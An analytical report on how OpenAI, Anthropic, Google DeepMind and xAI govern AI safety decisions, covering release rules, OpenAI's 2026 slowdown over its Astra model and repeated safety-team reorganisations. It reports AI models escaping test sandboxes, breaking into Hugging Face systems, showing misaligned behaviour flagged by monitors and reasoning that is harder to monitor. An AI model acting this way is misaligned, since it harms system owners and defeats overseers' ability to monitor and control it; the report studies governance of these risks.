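| Who reviews the evidence? | Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts and other staff | Launch Review forum |
| Who decides? | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Launch Review forum |
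| Can a reviewer block the release? | No | The officer can; staff who comment cannot | The forum can withhold approval |
| What can the board do? | Reverse the decision | Usually hears afterwards; must approve if the case rests largely on comparison with rivals | Some Alphabet directors sit on a council that makes recommendations |
| When do outsiders review it? | When OpenAI thinks it necessary and testers are available | In certain cases, or when the trust asks | Where Google DeepMind thinks it appropriate |
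| What if a rival has weaker safeguards? | OpenAI may lower its own, under set conditions | Board and trust must approve if this is a major reason to proceed | One factor in judging the remaining risk |

A company that is falling behind may be tempted to justify a release by arguing that a rival has already released a similar model, so rules about rivals matter. OpenAI may loosen its safeguards on these grounds only after rigorously confirming that a rival has released such a model without comparable safeguards. It must also announce the change, keep its protections stronger than the rival's, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind may consider what other public models can already do when it judges how much risk its own release would add.

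Anthropic used to promise safeguards that would keep its own models' risk acceptable, whatever other companies did. It now promises to delay a highly capable model only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead or when all its competitors have strong safeguards. It says it may also pause in other cases. Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if one careful company paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace.

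### After the launch

A company keeps collecting evidence after release, when far more people try to break the model than could before. OpenAI (2025) said in an update for the Paris AI summit that the teams that monitor its products and act against abusive users pass what they learn to the safety teams working on new models. Google releases products in new regions and languages in stages, partly to leave time for safety work.

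OpenAI decides every six months whether to update its formal report on the risks of its most capable models. In the EU it also has to reconsider a report sooner if, for example, a serious incident undermines the original case for release. OpenAI records in advance the foreseeable conditions in which that case might fail. Suppose the company released a model because its filters stopped 95 per cent of dangerous requests. If someone then published a trick that cut the figure to 50 per cent, the case for release would no longer hold.

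OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires a review of the safeguards when there is good evidence that they are failing, but it does not require OpenAI to withdraw the model during the review.

### A release without a safety report

On 14 April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without publishing a safety report. Companies commonly published one at launch, and OpenAI had committed to doing so at a summit in Seoul in 2024. According to Obsolete, OpenAI told TechCrunch that it would not publish a separate system card because "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model". OpenAI's announcement had promoted GPT-4.1 as a large improvement on its flagship model, GPT-4o, in areas such as coding.

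OpenAI's defence depends on who defines a frontier model. The new Preparedness Framework, published the next day, gives the Safety Advisory Group the final decision on doubtful cases and also covers smaller updates that prove much more capable than expected. A company could use such a rule either to examine a model like GPT-4.1 or to declare it exempt. OpenAI's explanation would have been more convincing if the company had published its test results with its reason for the exemption. OpenAI had also released its Deep Research tool weeks before the accompanying safety report, which did call it a frontier model.

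The Financial Times had reported a few days earlier that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the company's practices "continue to be really rigorous" and suggested that such descriptions were not very fair. Automated tests can legitimately shorten the work, and OpenAI wrote in its new framework that frequent releases required them. But a six-week laboratory study cannot inform a decision made in six days. Google, meanwhile, had still not published a safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

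### Why stronger models need earlier decisions

OpenAI's models reached three thresholds in a little over a year. OpenAI rated ChatGPT Agent High for biology in July 2025 and first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026. Astra reached Critical for cybersecurity that summer. Each threshold brought new requirements. A High rating for cybersecurity requires protections against misuse before release, and protections against misalignment before OpenAI deploys the model widely among its own staff. Under the 2025 framework, a High rating for self-improvement requires only stronger security.

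A review just before public release comes too late for a model that can attack computers, because it can attack them during a test or while employees are using it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra's new alignment tests as "blocking", meaning that staff could not use the model until it passed.

The other two companies have weaker rules at this stage. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than its earlier models, so employees may have been using the model for weeks before the public can read the analysis. Google DeepMind requires safeguards against misuse only before external release. It requires safeguards against misalignment and dangerous research abilities before both external release and high-risk internal use, but not for further development.

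The companies also need tighter security as models improve. OpenAI requires strict access limits, encryption and constant monitoring for models at High, and stricter measures for Astra. Anthropic goes further for models that can automate AI research, recommending that developers be able to stop any insider, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting round the company's rules on how people may use its models. As with its other industry-wide recommendations, Anthropic does not promise to do this itself. The safeguard would matter most at a company where the chief executive also has the final say on releases.

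Companies also have less time for each decision. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 in November. Its framework lets it reuse safeguards, and it expects most releases to need few new ones. Anthropic had already found in 2024 that a full assessment every three months left its teams too little time to test thoroughly and improve their methods, so it lengthened the interval to six months. Fewer, deeper assessments are probably more informative, but a company that releases models faster than it completes assessments has to decide how far an old assessment applies to a new model.

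### OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026

OpenAI first had to apply its rules for the Critical threshold in the summer of 2026. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded from expert assessments and several days of internal tests that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, which was still in development. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

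By 1 September OpenAI was sure that Astra met the threshold. In the experts' tests, opening a single file was enough for its browser attack to escape the sandbox and run commands on the computer. Its attack on the operating system turned an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine.

OpenAI held back several kinds of work that summer:

- It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, including some of Astra's training.
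- From 7 August, it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.
- It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.
- It was still holding back some smaller experimental training runs on 1 September.

Smaller training runs and tests continued under tighter controls, as did product work. OpenAI prioritised moving safety and alignment work to the newly secured systems. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, the pause was the first time the company had halted parts of its development over safety concerns.

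The threshold was only part of the reason for the two-week pause. In its 1 September account, OpenAI dates the pause from the incident in July, when its models broke into systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face. Yet OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Its 18 August statement mentions both the incident and the early evidence about Astra. The threshold process clearly led to the restrictions on Astra from 7 August, but OpenAI might well have paused training after the incident even without a Preparedness Framework.

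It is also debatable whether OpenAI did what the framework required. OpenAI had promised that if a model reached Critical, it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It had also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August, eleven days after its first warning about Astra, it still described the update as future work.

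OpenAI could answer that it allowed only work that met its new security requirements, and that these had by then become the Critical standard in practice. A stricter reading would require OpenAI to finish and publish the standard before resuming any development of the model. The original wording slightly favours the stricter reading, because "halt" is stronger than "slow". But it also lets OpenAI write the standard that ends the halt, so the company could always have made the halt short.

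On 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement, OpenAI released Astra with limits on its most advanced cyber abilities. The company judged that the safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough to satisfy its framework. Part of the evidence came from a simulation with more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, in which monitors flagged Astra for serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as they flagged GPT-5.6 Sol. Whoever approved the release also accepted that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

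OpenAI's account does not name the person who ordered the slowdown. Under the framework, Altman or a delegate makes the decision, but the company's public posts say only that "we" reached each conclusion. Its two August statements, its September update and its safety overview do not mention the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained the slowdown to reporters, but that does not show that he ordered it. The Next Web pointed out in August that OpenAI had not said who made the decision.

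The decision to restart on 28 August is just as anonymous, though it may have been harder. An alarming test result is a clear reason to slow down. Three weeks later, someone had to judge whether the repairs were good enough, with expensive computers waiting and competitors still at work. OpenAI could show that its process worked by publishing the advisory group's recommendations for both decisions, with technical secrets removed, and stating whether the leadership followed them.

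OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alarms now lets people well below the chief executive, in the safety, security and research teams, pause a suspicious training run or test. It does not let them stop a launch if they think the safety case is weak.

### What the law requires inside the company

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe the internal governance practices that ensure they carry out their own safety processes. They must also explain how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The law lets each company choose its committees and who makes the final decision, but a company that breaks its published framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

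SB 53 also bars companies from punishing employees responsible for safety for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. Companies must publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The law defines frontier models by the computing power used in training, so a company can no longer avoid reporting merely by saying that it does not consider a model to be at the frontier.

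The EU's Code of Practice is more specific about responsibilities. Signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and independently checking that it is effective. The people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Signatories must also promote a healthy risk culture, in which employees can question decisions without fear of punishment. METR (2025), which drafted a model framework based on the Californian and European rules, notes that the Code requires a "state-of-the-art" framework, meaning one that goes beyond best practice.

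OpenAI's Irish subsidiary is responsible for complying with the Code, and its board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. OpenAI must record why it considers a model's risks acceptable, assess its compliance framework at least once a year, and show important changes to the Irish board and the Safety and Security Committee. But for details of who decides on a release, the document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework, under which the chief executive can still reject the advisory group's recommendation. The document also gives no figures for safety staff, budgets or computing power, so outsiders cannot use it to judge whether the people responsible have enough resources.

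### A proposal for shared limits

Pachocki told reporters in August that it was important to build tools for coordinating this kind of slowdown "across labs and across countries". Altman and Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed that AI developers agree on a series of limits to how far models may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. A model with a perplexity of 8 is roughly as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

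The Critical threshold that slowed Astra concerned one dangerous ability at one company. The proposed limits would apply to general ability and bind competitors too, which would weaken the argument that a careful company only falls behind by waiting. They could also bring some of Anthropic's conditional promises into force. Anthropic has said that once all its competitors can show strong safeguards, it will match their protections and delay its models if necessary. Someone would still have to decide whether a company's safeguards were adequate. If each chief executive decided alone, the shared limits would have the same weakness as OpenAI's present framework.

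## How has OpenAI reorganised its safety staff, and why?

OpenAI has reorganised its safety staff every year since 2023. It has closed three safety teams and moved their members to other work, and it denies a report that it closed a fourth. The company has usually said the changes would help it coordinate its safety work better. Critics, including some former employees, think it has lost the people best placed to slow it down.

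| Team | Job | Formed | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Systems | Safe release of advanced models | By December 2023 | Moved under a research leader in July 2026 |
| Superalignment | Aligning AI more intelligent than people | July 2023 | Closed in May 2024 |
| Preparedness | Assessing and reducing catastrophic risks | October 2023 | Work divided by subject in 2026; OpenAI denies closing the team |
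| AGI Readiness | Advising on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | Before October 2024 | Closed in October 2024 |
| Mission Alignment | Promoting OpenAI's mission that AGI should benefit everyone | September 2024 | Closed in February 2026 |

Press accounts often confuse these teams. Mission Alignment was probably not the successor to Superalignment, although The Next Web calls it that and Gizmodo says it seems to have been. Superalignment did technical research, and OpenAI gave it less than four years to work out how to make superintelligent systems safe. Mission Alignment existed to promote the company's mission and had seven employees when it closed, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Calcalist wrongly lists Mission Alignment among the predecessors of Preparedness, which OpenAI announced eleven months before Mission Alignment.

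### Three teams replace one division

Dave Willner stepped down in July 2023 as OpenAI's head of trust and safety, the technology industry's usual name for the staff who deal with abuse of a product. OpenAI formed its Superalignment team the same month, according to The Verge's *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken ‘a backseat to shiny products’*. On 26 October it announced the Preparedness team, whose subjects included nuclear threats, as Roth (2023) reported in *OpenAI forms new team to assess ‘catastrophic risks’ of AI*.

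By December OpenAI had stopped looking for Willner's successor. It replaced the trust and safety team with three teams, Safety Systems, Superalignment and Preparedness, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). The headline is slightly misleading, because at least two of the three already existed. Obsolete dates the Preparedness team to December, but that was when OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework.

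The new structure divided the work roughly by how far off the danger was. Safety Systems dealt with models that OpenAI was releasing, Preparedness assessed what those models might make possible, and Superalignment worked on AI that did not exist yet. Superalignment therefore had no product of its own to delay, and it depended on the company's leaders for people and computing power.

### Jan Leike's complaint

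OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in the same week of May 2024, and OpenAI closed the team and spread its work across the company. On 17 May, Leike publicly complained about "shiny products". He said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's core priorities for some time, until "we finally reached a breaking point" (Fortune, 2024).

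Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* reports Leike's complaint that his team had spent months "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power, though OpenAI had promised it a fifth of the company's supply. He wanted OpenAI to spend much more of its effort on security, monitoring, preparedness, resistance to attacks, alignment, confidentiality and societal impact. Altman had given Lex Fridman a similar list two months earlier. The two apparently agreed about what safety includes but disagreed about how much of the company should work on it.

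Leike's account suggests that a separate department is not enough to protect safety work. Superalignment had its own name, a co-founder of the company as one of its leaders and a public promise of resources, but it still didn't get the resources it needed. A separate team has little leverage when other executives control resources it cannot work without.

Altman and Greg Brockman replied the next day. They wrote that OpenAI had to keep strengthening its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They did not yet know when the company would reach its safety bar for releases, they said, and "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines".

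Later that month OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee, whose original members included directors and five employees. By April 2025 only two of the five, head of security Matt Knight and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, were still in the same or similar jobs at OpenAI, according to Obsolete. Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board* that OpenAI widened the committee's powers when Altman left it in September 2024.

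### Preparedness and AGI Readiness in 2024

Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led Preparedness until July 2024, when Altman announced that Mądry was working on a new research project. Altman put two other executives, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng, in charge of the team. Altman called the change part of "unifying our safety work" (Kaur and Biswas, 2024, *OpenAI assigns new project to AI safety leader Madry in revamp*).

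An OpenAI spokesperson said that Mądry would have a bigger role in research. A former senior employee told Obsolete that the move was particularly alarming because Mądry had once been the only person in a safety job "who was empowered at all". Both could be right, since a promotion for Mądry could still have left Preparedness with less influence.

The spokesperson also told Reuters that the team's job was to help evaluate the AGI readiness of OpenAI's models, which may explain some of the later confusion with the AGI Readiness team, led by Miles Brundage. Brundage resigned in October 2024. According to his farewell message, reproduced in Obsolete's *End of an Era*, the economists, who had recently been part of the team, moved under OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. The others joined various teams, and Brundage arranged to transfer some projects to Mission Alignment, which Joshua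 Achiam was then building. AGI Readiness is therefore a better candidate than Superalignment for Mission Alignment's predecessor.

Brundage's reasons for leaving were milder than Leike's. He wanted more independence and had come to find OpenAI's restrictions on publishing too tight. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer was ready for AGI, but he did not think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this. The company offered to support his later work.

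In his farewell, Brundage also wrote that some colleagues had told him they were sad to lose him because he had been willing to raise concerns. He thought they were assuming that speaking up was risky and that only certain people could do it. He believed most people overestimate the risk, and he urged them to speak up themselves. His own career supports this view, since he had raised concerns for years and kept a senior job. But a senior adviser with a public reputation is safer than a new engineer, so his colleagues may have judged their own position correctly.

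### Who decided, and who did the work

Weng left OpenAI in November 2024, and Johannes Heidecke, who had joined in 2021 as a safety analyst, succeeded her as head of Safety Systems. Candela stopped leading Preparedness in spring 2025. He announced that April that he had become an "intern" on a team working on healthcare uses of AI, because he wanted to build things again after years as a manager.

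An OpenAI spokesperson then told Obsolete that the company had made a wider change, bringing "all governance under the Safety Advisory Group" and spreading the preparedness work across teams for capabilities, evaluations and safety measures. For example, if one team found that a model could explain how to make a toxin, another would build a filter, and the advisory group would decide whether the filter was good enough.

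This arrangement has the advantage that the people who build a safeguard do not also have to judge it. However, the group depends on what the teams send it, and each team needs to know what the others have done. A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures at OpenAI were "very siloed" and that it was never clear what the company had promised, whether it had kept the promise, or who was working on it.

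OpenAI partly reversed the change within a year, when it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026 as head of preparedness.

That same month OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team, as it confirmed to TechCrunch. The company had earlier described the team's aim as making its systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values" (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*). The loss was smaller than headlines about the end of an alignment team suggested. Seven people moved to other jobs, and Achiam became OpenAI's chief futurist, a post he left five months later.

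### The merger of July 2026

Heidecke's departure became public on 10 July 2026. *OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the departure followed a reorganisation intended to integrate the safety and research teams. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams, became interim head of Safety Systems under Glaese.

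Chen gave speed as the main reason. He wrote that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had shortened greatly, so the company had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". In a separate statement to Wired, he argued for involving safety staff earlier.

OpenAI was releasing models quickly. It had released GPT-5.6 that week, and GPT-6 Astra followed about eight weeks later. If a safety team needs four weeks and starts only when a model is finished, it uses half of an eight-week cycle. Starting during training lets the team finish in time for the launch, and it may find faults while researchers can still train them away. OpenAI had found that GPT-5.6 showed some worrying forms of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier models, which gave it a new reason to look for faults early.

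But OpenAI chose its own release schedule. It could also have reduced the coordination problem by releasing models less often, or by letting the head of safety set the dates. Chen takes the pace of releases for granted and fits the safety work around it. Someone who thinks the pace itself is the danger will find the argument unconvincing, even if every step is correct.

The merger was less drastic than the closing of Superalignment. Safety Systems moved into the research organisation, but it kept its own head and remained a central safety team, and its staff were not scattered among teams with other jobs. The research leader in charge was an alignment specialist, so she probably already thought misalignment mattered.

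The bigger change put more layers of management between the safety staff and the chief executive. Until March 2026, Altman had overseen the safety and security teams directly. The Information reported that he gave this up to concentrate on raising money, supply chains and building data centres. After July, a warning from Jain would normally have to go through Glaese and Chen before it reached Altman. Each of them could support it, but each also had research deadlines to meet. But research leaders who understand a worrying test result might act on it faster than a chief executive who is busy financing data centres.

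### Does OpenAI still have a Preparedness team?

The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July. On 18 August, an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and pointed to the research leaders for the three tracked dangers, who report to Jain. The Next Web, which had published an article based on the Financial Times report, added the denial and admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment first. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its story at that point.

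The two accounts agree on most of the facts. In both, senior staff divide the work by subject, and nobody appears to have lost a job. Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI and now works on what could happen when AI systems improve themselves. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* noted in July that the company still had a head of preparedness. The August denial did not name anyone in that role.

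The dispute may therefore be about what counts as a team. Suppose 20 people used to report to Scandinaro and now report to three subject leaders under Jain. OpenAI and a reporter could then both be telling the truth, because the same people would be doing the same work but their old unit would be gone. "Disbanded" is probably too strong if the staff still work together on preparedness. But OpenAI's denial does not contradict the most important part of the report, that responsibility for severe risks is no longer one leader's only job. Jain oversees all three subjects, but she also runs the rest of Safety Systems.

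The Next Web originally reported that senior people "inside the teams shipping the product" would make the decision about a dangerous model. That is doubtful, because OpenAI later said these leaders report to the head of safety, so they don't work for a product manager.

OpenAI gave Astra its Critical rating in September, so people at the company were still running the tests and applying the framework, though not necessarily on a team called Preparedness.

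OpenAI has frequently changed the Preparedness team's leadership and structure, though the team's present status is harder to establish. Mądry led it for about nine months, Candela for about eight and Scandinaro for about five, so the team apparently had no permanent head for roughly eleven of the 33 months between October 2023 and July 2026. OpenAI put the work under one leader, spread it out, hired another leader and divided it again. A head who stays five months has little time to learn which warnings the company tends to ignore, let alone to gain the authority to insist that it act on one.

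### Closer to the models, or easier to overrule?

These changes may mean that OpenAI has gradually moved safety work closer to the people who make the models. If so, we would expect safety staff to intervene earlier, during training and internal use, as well as just before a launch. The changes may instead mean that OpenAI has lost leaders who could object. In that case, we would expect it to stop fewer models, leave safety posts empty or fill them with less powerful people, and hear its sharpest criticism from departing staff.

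OpenAI has begun to intervene earlier. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model trained to work on long tasks. Employees trying the model saw failures that existing tests had missed, and OpenAI paused their access. Before restoring limited access, it built new tests from the failures, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. The case shows how it can help for safety staff to work closely with model developers, because the problems appeared in use and fixing them required changes to the model. However, OpenAI published this account only ten days after news of the merger, so much of the work had probably happened under the old structure.

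The August slowdown is stronger evidence that somebody could still stop work on a model. *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch*, an article by Smith (2026) on the conservative site RedState, reports a further case in late September, when OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. These events refute the simplest version of the critics' case, that nobody at OpenAI could stop a model after July.

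They do not show that the merger helped. Politicians and regulators were asking questions after the Hugging Face break-in, and almost any company would have become more careful, however it was organised. Delaying a profitable model in a year with no public embarrassment would be much better evidence that safety staff had gained influence.

Critics also had reason to ask whether OpenAI was rating its models strictly enough. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that some safety experts thought the break-in might mean OpenAI had already passed its own Critical threshold, though the company was treating GPT-5.6 as High. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that if the break-in did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain much more about how the threshold worked. One possible explanation in the article was that the threshold required a more severe kind of flaw,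 such as one giving deep control of a computer's operating system. OpenAI's experts found Astra capable of such an attack before the company rated it Critical. OpenAI may therefore have applied the rule consistently, but it had not explained the rule well enough for outsiders to tell.

The prediction about leaders fits the record better. Leike, Brundage, Weng, Heidecke and Achiam all left, as did the alignment lead John Schulman in August 2024 and Sandhini Agarwal, a former head of the Safety Advisory Group, in July 2026. The ethics chief, Chloé Bakalar, left within a year of starting. Still, the safety posts were more stable than this list may suggest. Gizmodo joked that a head of safety at OpenAI "is pretty much always leaving", but most of the people it listed held different jobs. Between Weng's departure and the end of 2026, Safety Systems changed heads only once, when Jain took over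 from Heidecke.

In little more than a month in the summer of 2026, OpenAI also lost its second-in-command, Fidji Simo, along with its former chief operating officer and its chief revenue officer. One source told Axios that the departures were an overdue removal of underperforming leaders. The source gave no evidence about the safety leaders in particular, and the claim would suit the people who stayed.

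People also left for different reasons. Leike said he had lost an argument about priorities, Brundage mainly wanted to publish freely, and Candela wanted to write code. Gizmodo acknowledged that it had no direct evidence linking Heidecke's departure to cutting safety procedures to release products faster. It also offered a generous interpretation, that the industry is immature and the points at which a model needs checking keep changing. OpenAI's repeated rearrangement of Preparedness fits that interpretation quite well. If the company had simply wanted to weaken its safety staff, it would have had little reason to hire a new head from Anthropic in February.

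People leaving OpenAI have continued to voice criticism. David Robinson, who led transparency work on the safety team, resigned and argued that AI companies should be run like nuclear plants, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. Three dismissed safety researchers wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. These statements are evidence, but they come from a selected group, because employees who are content with their managers rarely say so in public letters.

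Frequent reorganisation may have done as much harm as any particular structure, because each change takes time to settle and a researcher who finds a problem in the meantime may not know whom to tell. Wired described a messy reorganisation of the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models, while, according to Axios, those models were escaping their test environments. The Financial Times reported that repeated reshuffles had frustrated staff.

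OpenAI does not appear to have changed its safety reporting lines again since August, but it has changed some of its working methods. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That would give safety staff a formal say well before launch, as Chen had promised. OpenAI was still working on a framework to put this into practice, and called a full safety case an aspiration.

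In November OpenAI also began letting outside assessors work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations that will examine its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The rules cover access to a secure workplace at OpenAI, conversations with employees, how disputes are resolved and how findings are published. An outside assessor does not depend on Glaese or Chen for promotion, and can ask staff privately whether anyone has overruled them.

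## Does it work to make safety everyone's job?

Elon Musk thinks an AI company can do without a safety department. In February 2026, former staff of his company xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, said that it no longer had a working safety organisation. Musk answered that "everyone's job is safety" and called the usual safety department a "fake department with no power" that exists to soothe outsiders. He said that his companies Tesla and SpaceX had no safety teams either, and that Tesla made the safest car. Unlike Altman's remark to Lex Fridman, Musk's answer leaves no room for dedicated safety teams.

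Musk is right that a safety department can be powerless, as the Superalignment team's struggle for computing power at OpenAI showed. A department can also make engineers careless, because they have less reason to look for mistakes if they expect reviewers to catch them. The engineer who wrote faulty code can often fix it in minutes, but a reviewer who finds it weeks later has to persuade somebody to reopen finished work.

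### Safety work at xAI

xAI was losing its safety staff when Musk made his claim. Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, reported on 11 February that two co-founders and at least six other researchers had left within weeks. One of the co-founders, Jimmy Ba, had led research and safety. Norman Mu, who led a team working on safety training, had also gone, as had the head of product safety, Vincent Stark, and Alex Chen, who led work on Grok's personality and behaviour.

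*What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* quotes a former employee who called safety "a dead org" at the company. Former staff also said engineers put changes into the live product with very little review. Ha (2026), in *Is safety is 'dead' at xAI?*, reports one former employee's claim that Musk was "actively" working to make Grok "more unhinged". These accounts come from very few people, at least one of whom had left before the February departures. But when Musk replied, he defended the lack of a safety department rather than denying it.

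The company had relied on specialists until then. In his farewell message, Mu credited his team with xAI's first Risk Management Framework, first model cards and first rounds of safety training. The August 2025 version of the framework said that xAI intended to appoint "risk owners" for the main dangers it covered, which is close to the opposite of making safety everyone's job.

Grok already had a bad record. In May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said someone had changed the chatbot's instructions without permission and bypassed its review process, and it promised tighter reviews and round-the-clock monitoring. In July, after another change, Grok praised Hitler on X, Musk's social network. Around the start of 2026, people used it to undress women and children in photographs. The OECD's *xAI's Grok Chatbot Generates Harmful Content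 Amid Lax Safety Controls* (2026), an AI-written entry in its incident database, puts the number of sexualised images at over a million.

These failures happened while xAI still had safety staff, so they don't test Musk's idea well. They are better evidence that a safety team achieves little if other people can ignore its procedures. A fairer test would compare Grok's record before and after the team left.

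A lawsuit points to a more practical difficulty. According to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), the engineer Devin Kim claims that he repeatedly told his supervisors the company was neglecting safety. He says xAI fired him in September 2025, before he was due to give its leaders a presentation on safety. If his allegations are true, an engineer who took Musk's principle seriously could complain only to the managers responsible for releasing Grok.

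### Do Tesla and SpaceX have no safety staff?

Both companies do have safety staff. US Federal Aviation Administration rules require SpaceX, like any company that launches rockets commercially, to maintain a safety organisation. It must also name a safety official who can examine all of its safety work and speak directly to the person in charge of the mission. SpaceX has also had a vice president for build and flight reliability. Hans Koenigsmann held the post until 2021, when Bill Gerstenmaier, formerly NASA's head of human spaceflight, succeeded him.

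For flights with astronauts, SpaceX also had to satisfy NASA. In April 2019 a Crew Dragon capsule exploded during a ground test. SpaceX investigated with NASA's help, replaced the valves that had caused the explosion and carried no astronauts until May 2020. The capsule has had a good record since then, partly because NASA, as the customer, could refuse to fly.

However responsible Tesla's engineers feel for safety, other people also judge whether its cars are safe. Tesla runs its own crash-test laboratory, and in 2017 it appointed a vice president for environment, health and safety, though that job mainly concerned its workers. Outside bodies also crash-test its cars. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million of them after the US road safety regulator found that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive.

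SpaceX's factories and launch sites may be a better test of Musk's principle, because outsiders have less control there. In 2023 Reuters documented at least 600 injuries to SpaceX workers since 2014. The company's site near Brownsville, Texas, had 4.8 injuries per 100 workers in 2022, six times the industry average of 0.8. Some current and former employees blamed haste and an expectation that workers would look after their own safety. These figures don't support the approach, though some of the difference is probably because a fast-growing building site is more dangerous than an established factory.

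### Diffusion of responsibility

When a problem belongs to everyone, each person may feel less obliged to act because others could act instead. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. John Darley and Bibb Latané tested it in 1968 by having students talk over an intercom from separate rooms, then playing a recording of a participant who seemed to be having a seizure. Among students who believed they were the only listener, 85 per cent went for help before the seizure ended. The figure fell to 62 per cent when students believed one other person was listening, and to 31 per cent when they believed four others were.

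On these figures, a victim is not necessarily less likely to get help from a large group. If five listeners each have a 31 per cent chance of acting, and act independently, the chance that at least one does so is 84 per cent (1 − 0.69⁵), almost the same as for one listener alone. Help is slower, though. Students who thought they were alone took 52 seconds on average, and those in the largest group took 166. By the same arithmetic, five engineers all told to watch for a fault might be no better than one engineer who knows that it is her job.

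Real emergencies can turn out better. Richard Philpot and colleagues (2020) studied security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten, and the victim was more likely to get help when more people were present. But those bystanders could all see the conflict, whereas a dangerous fault in a model may first appear as an odd test result, a strange line in a log and a customer's complaint, each seen by a different person.

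At General Motors, nobody took responsibility for fixing an ignition switch that could cut a car's engine and disable its airbags. The company took about a decade to recall the cars, and its compensation fund accepted 124 claims for deaths. Anton Valukas, a lawyer who investigated for GM, described two habits in his 2014 report. In the "GM nod", everyone in a meeting agreed to a plan that nobody intended to carry out. In the "GM salute", people crossed their arms and pointed outwards at their colleagues. GM had safety staff and many committees at the time, so having a safety department does not prevent diffusion of responsibility either.

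### Sailors, nurses and reactor operators

Musk could find better support in research on high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work with unusually few accidents. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power. On a carrier's deck, even a junior sailor who sees a danger can stop flights. In one well-known case, a sailor reported losing a tool on deck, where an engine could have sucked it in. The ship sent its aircraft to land elsewhere while the crew searched, and the next day the commander praised the sailor in front of the crew.

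This works because the sailor nearest to the danger can act without first convincing an officer, and because a false alarm does not ruin a career. But the carrier also has specialists, such as landing officers who can order a pilot to abandon an approach. Navies train people for these jobs for years and do not earn more by landing more planes. The researchers chose organisations with good records, so they could not tell how many others had the same habits and suffered accidents anyway.

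Hospitals provide firmer evidence on combining the two kinds of work. Robert Haley and colleagues (1985) compared infection rates in 338 American hospitals between 1970 and 1976. The most effective programmes had a trained doctor in charge, at least one infection-control nurse for every 250 beds, organised monitoring, and regular reports that told surgeons their own infection rates. Haley and colleagues estimated that such programmes cut infections by about a third, while infections rose by 18 per cent in hospitals without effective ones. Surgeons and ward nurses still had to do most of the prevention. The study was observational, so better-run hospitals may have been more likely to set up good programmes.

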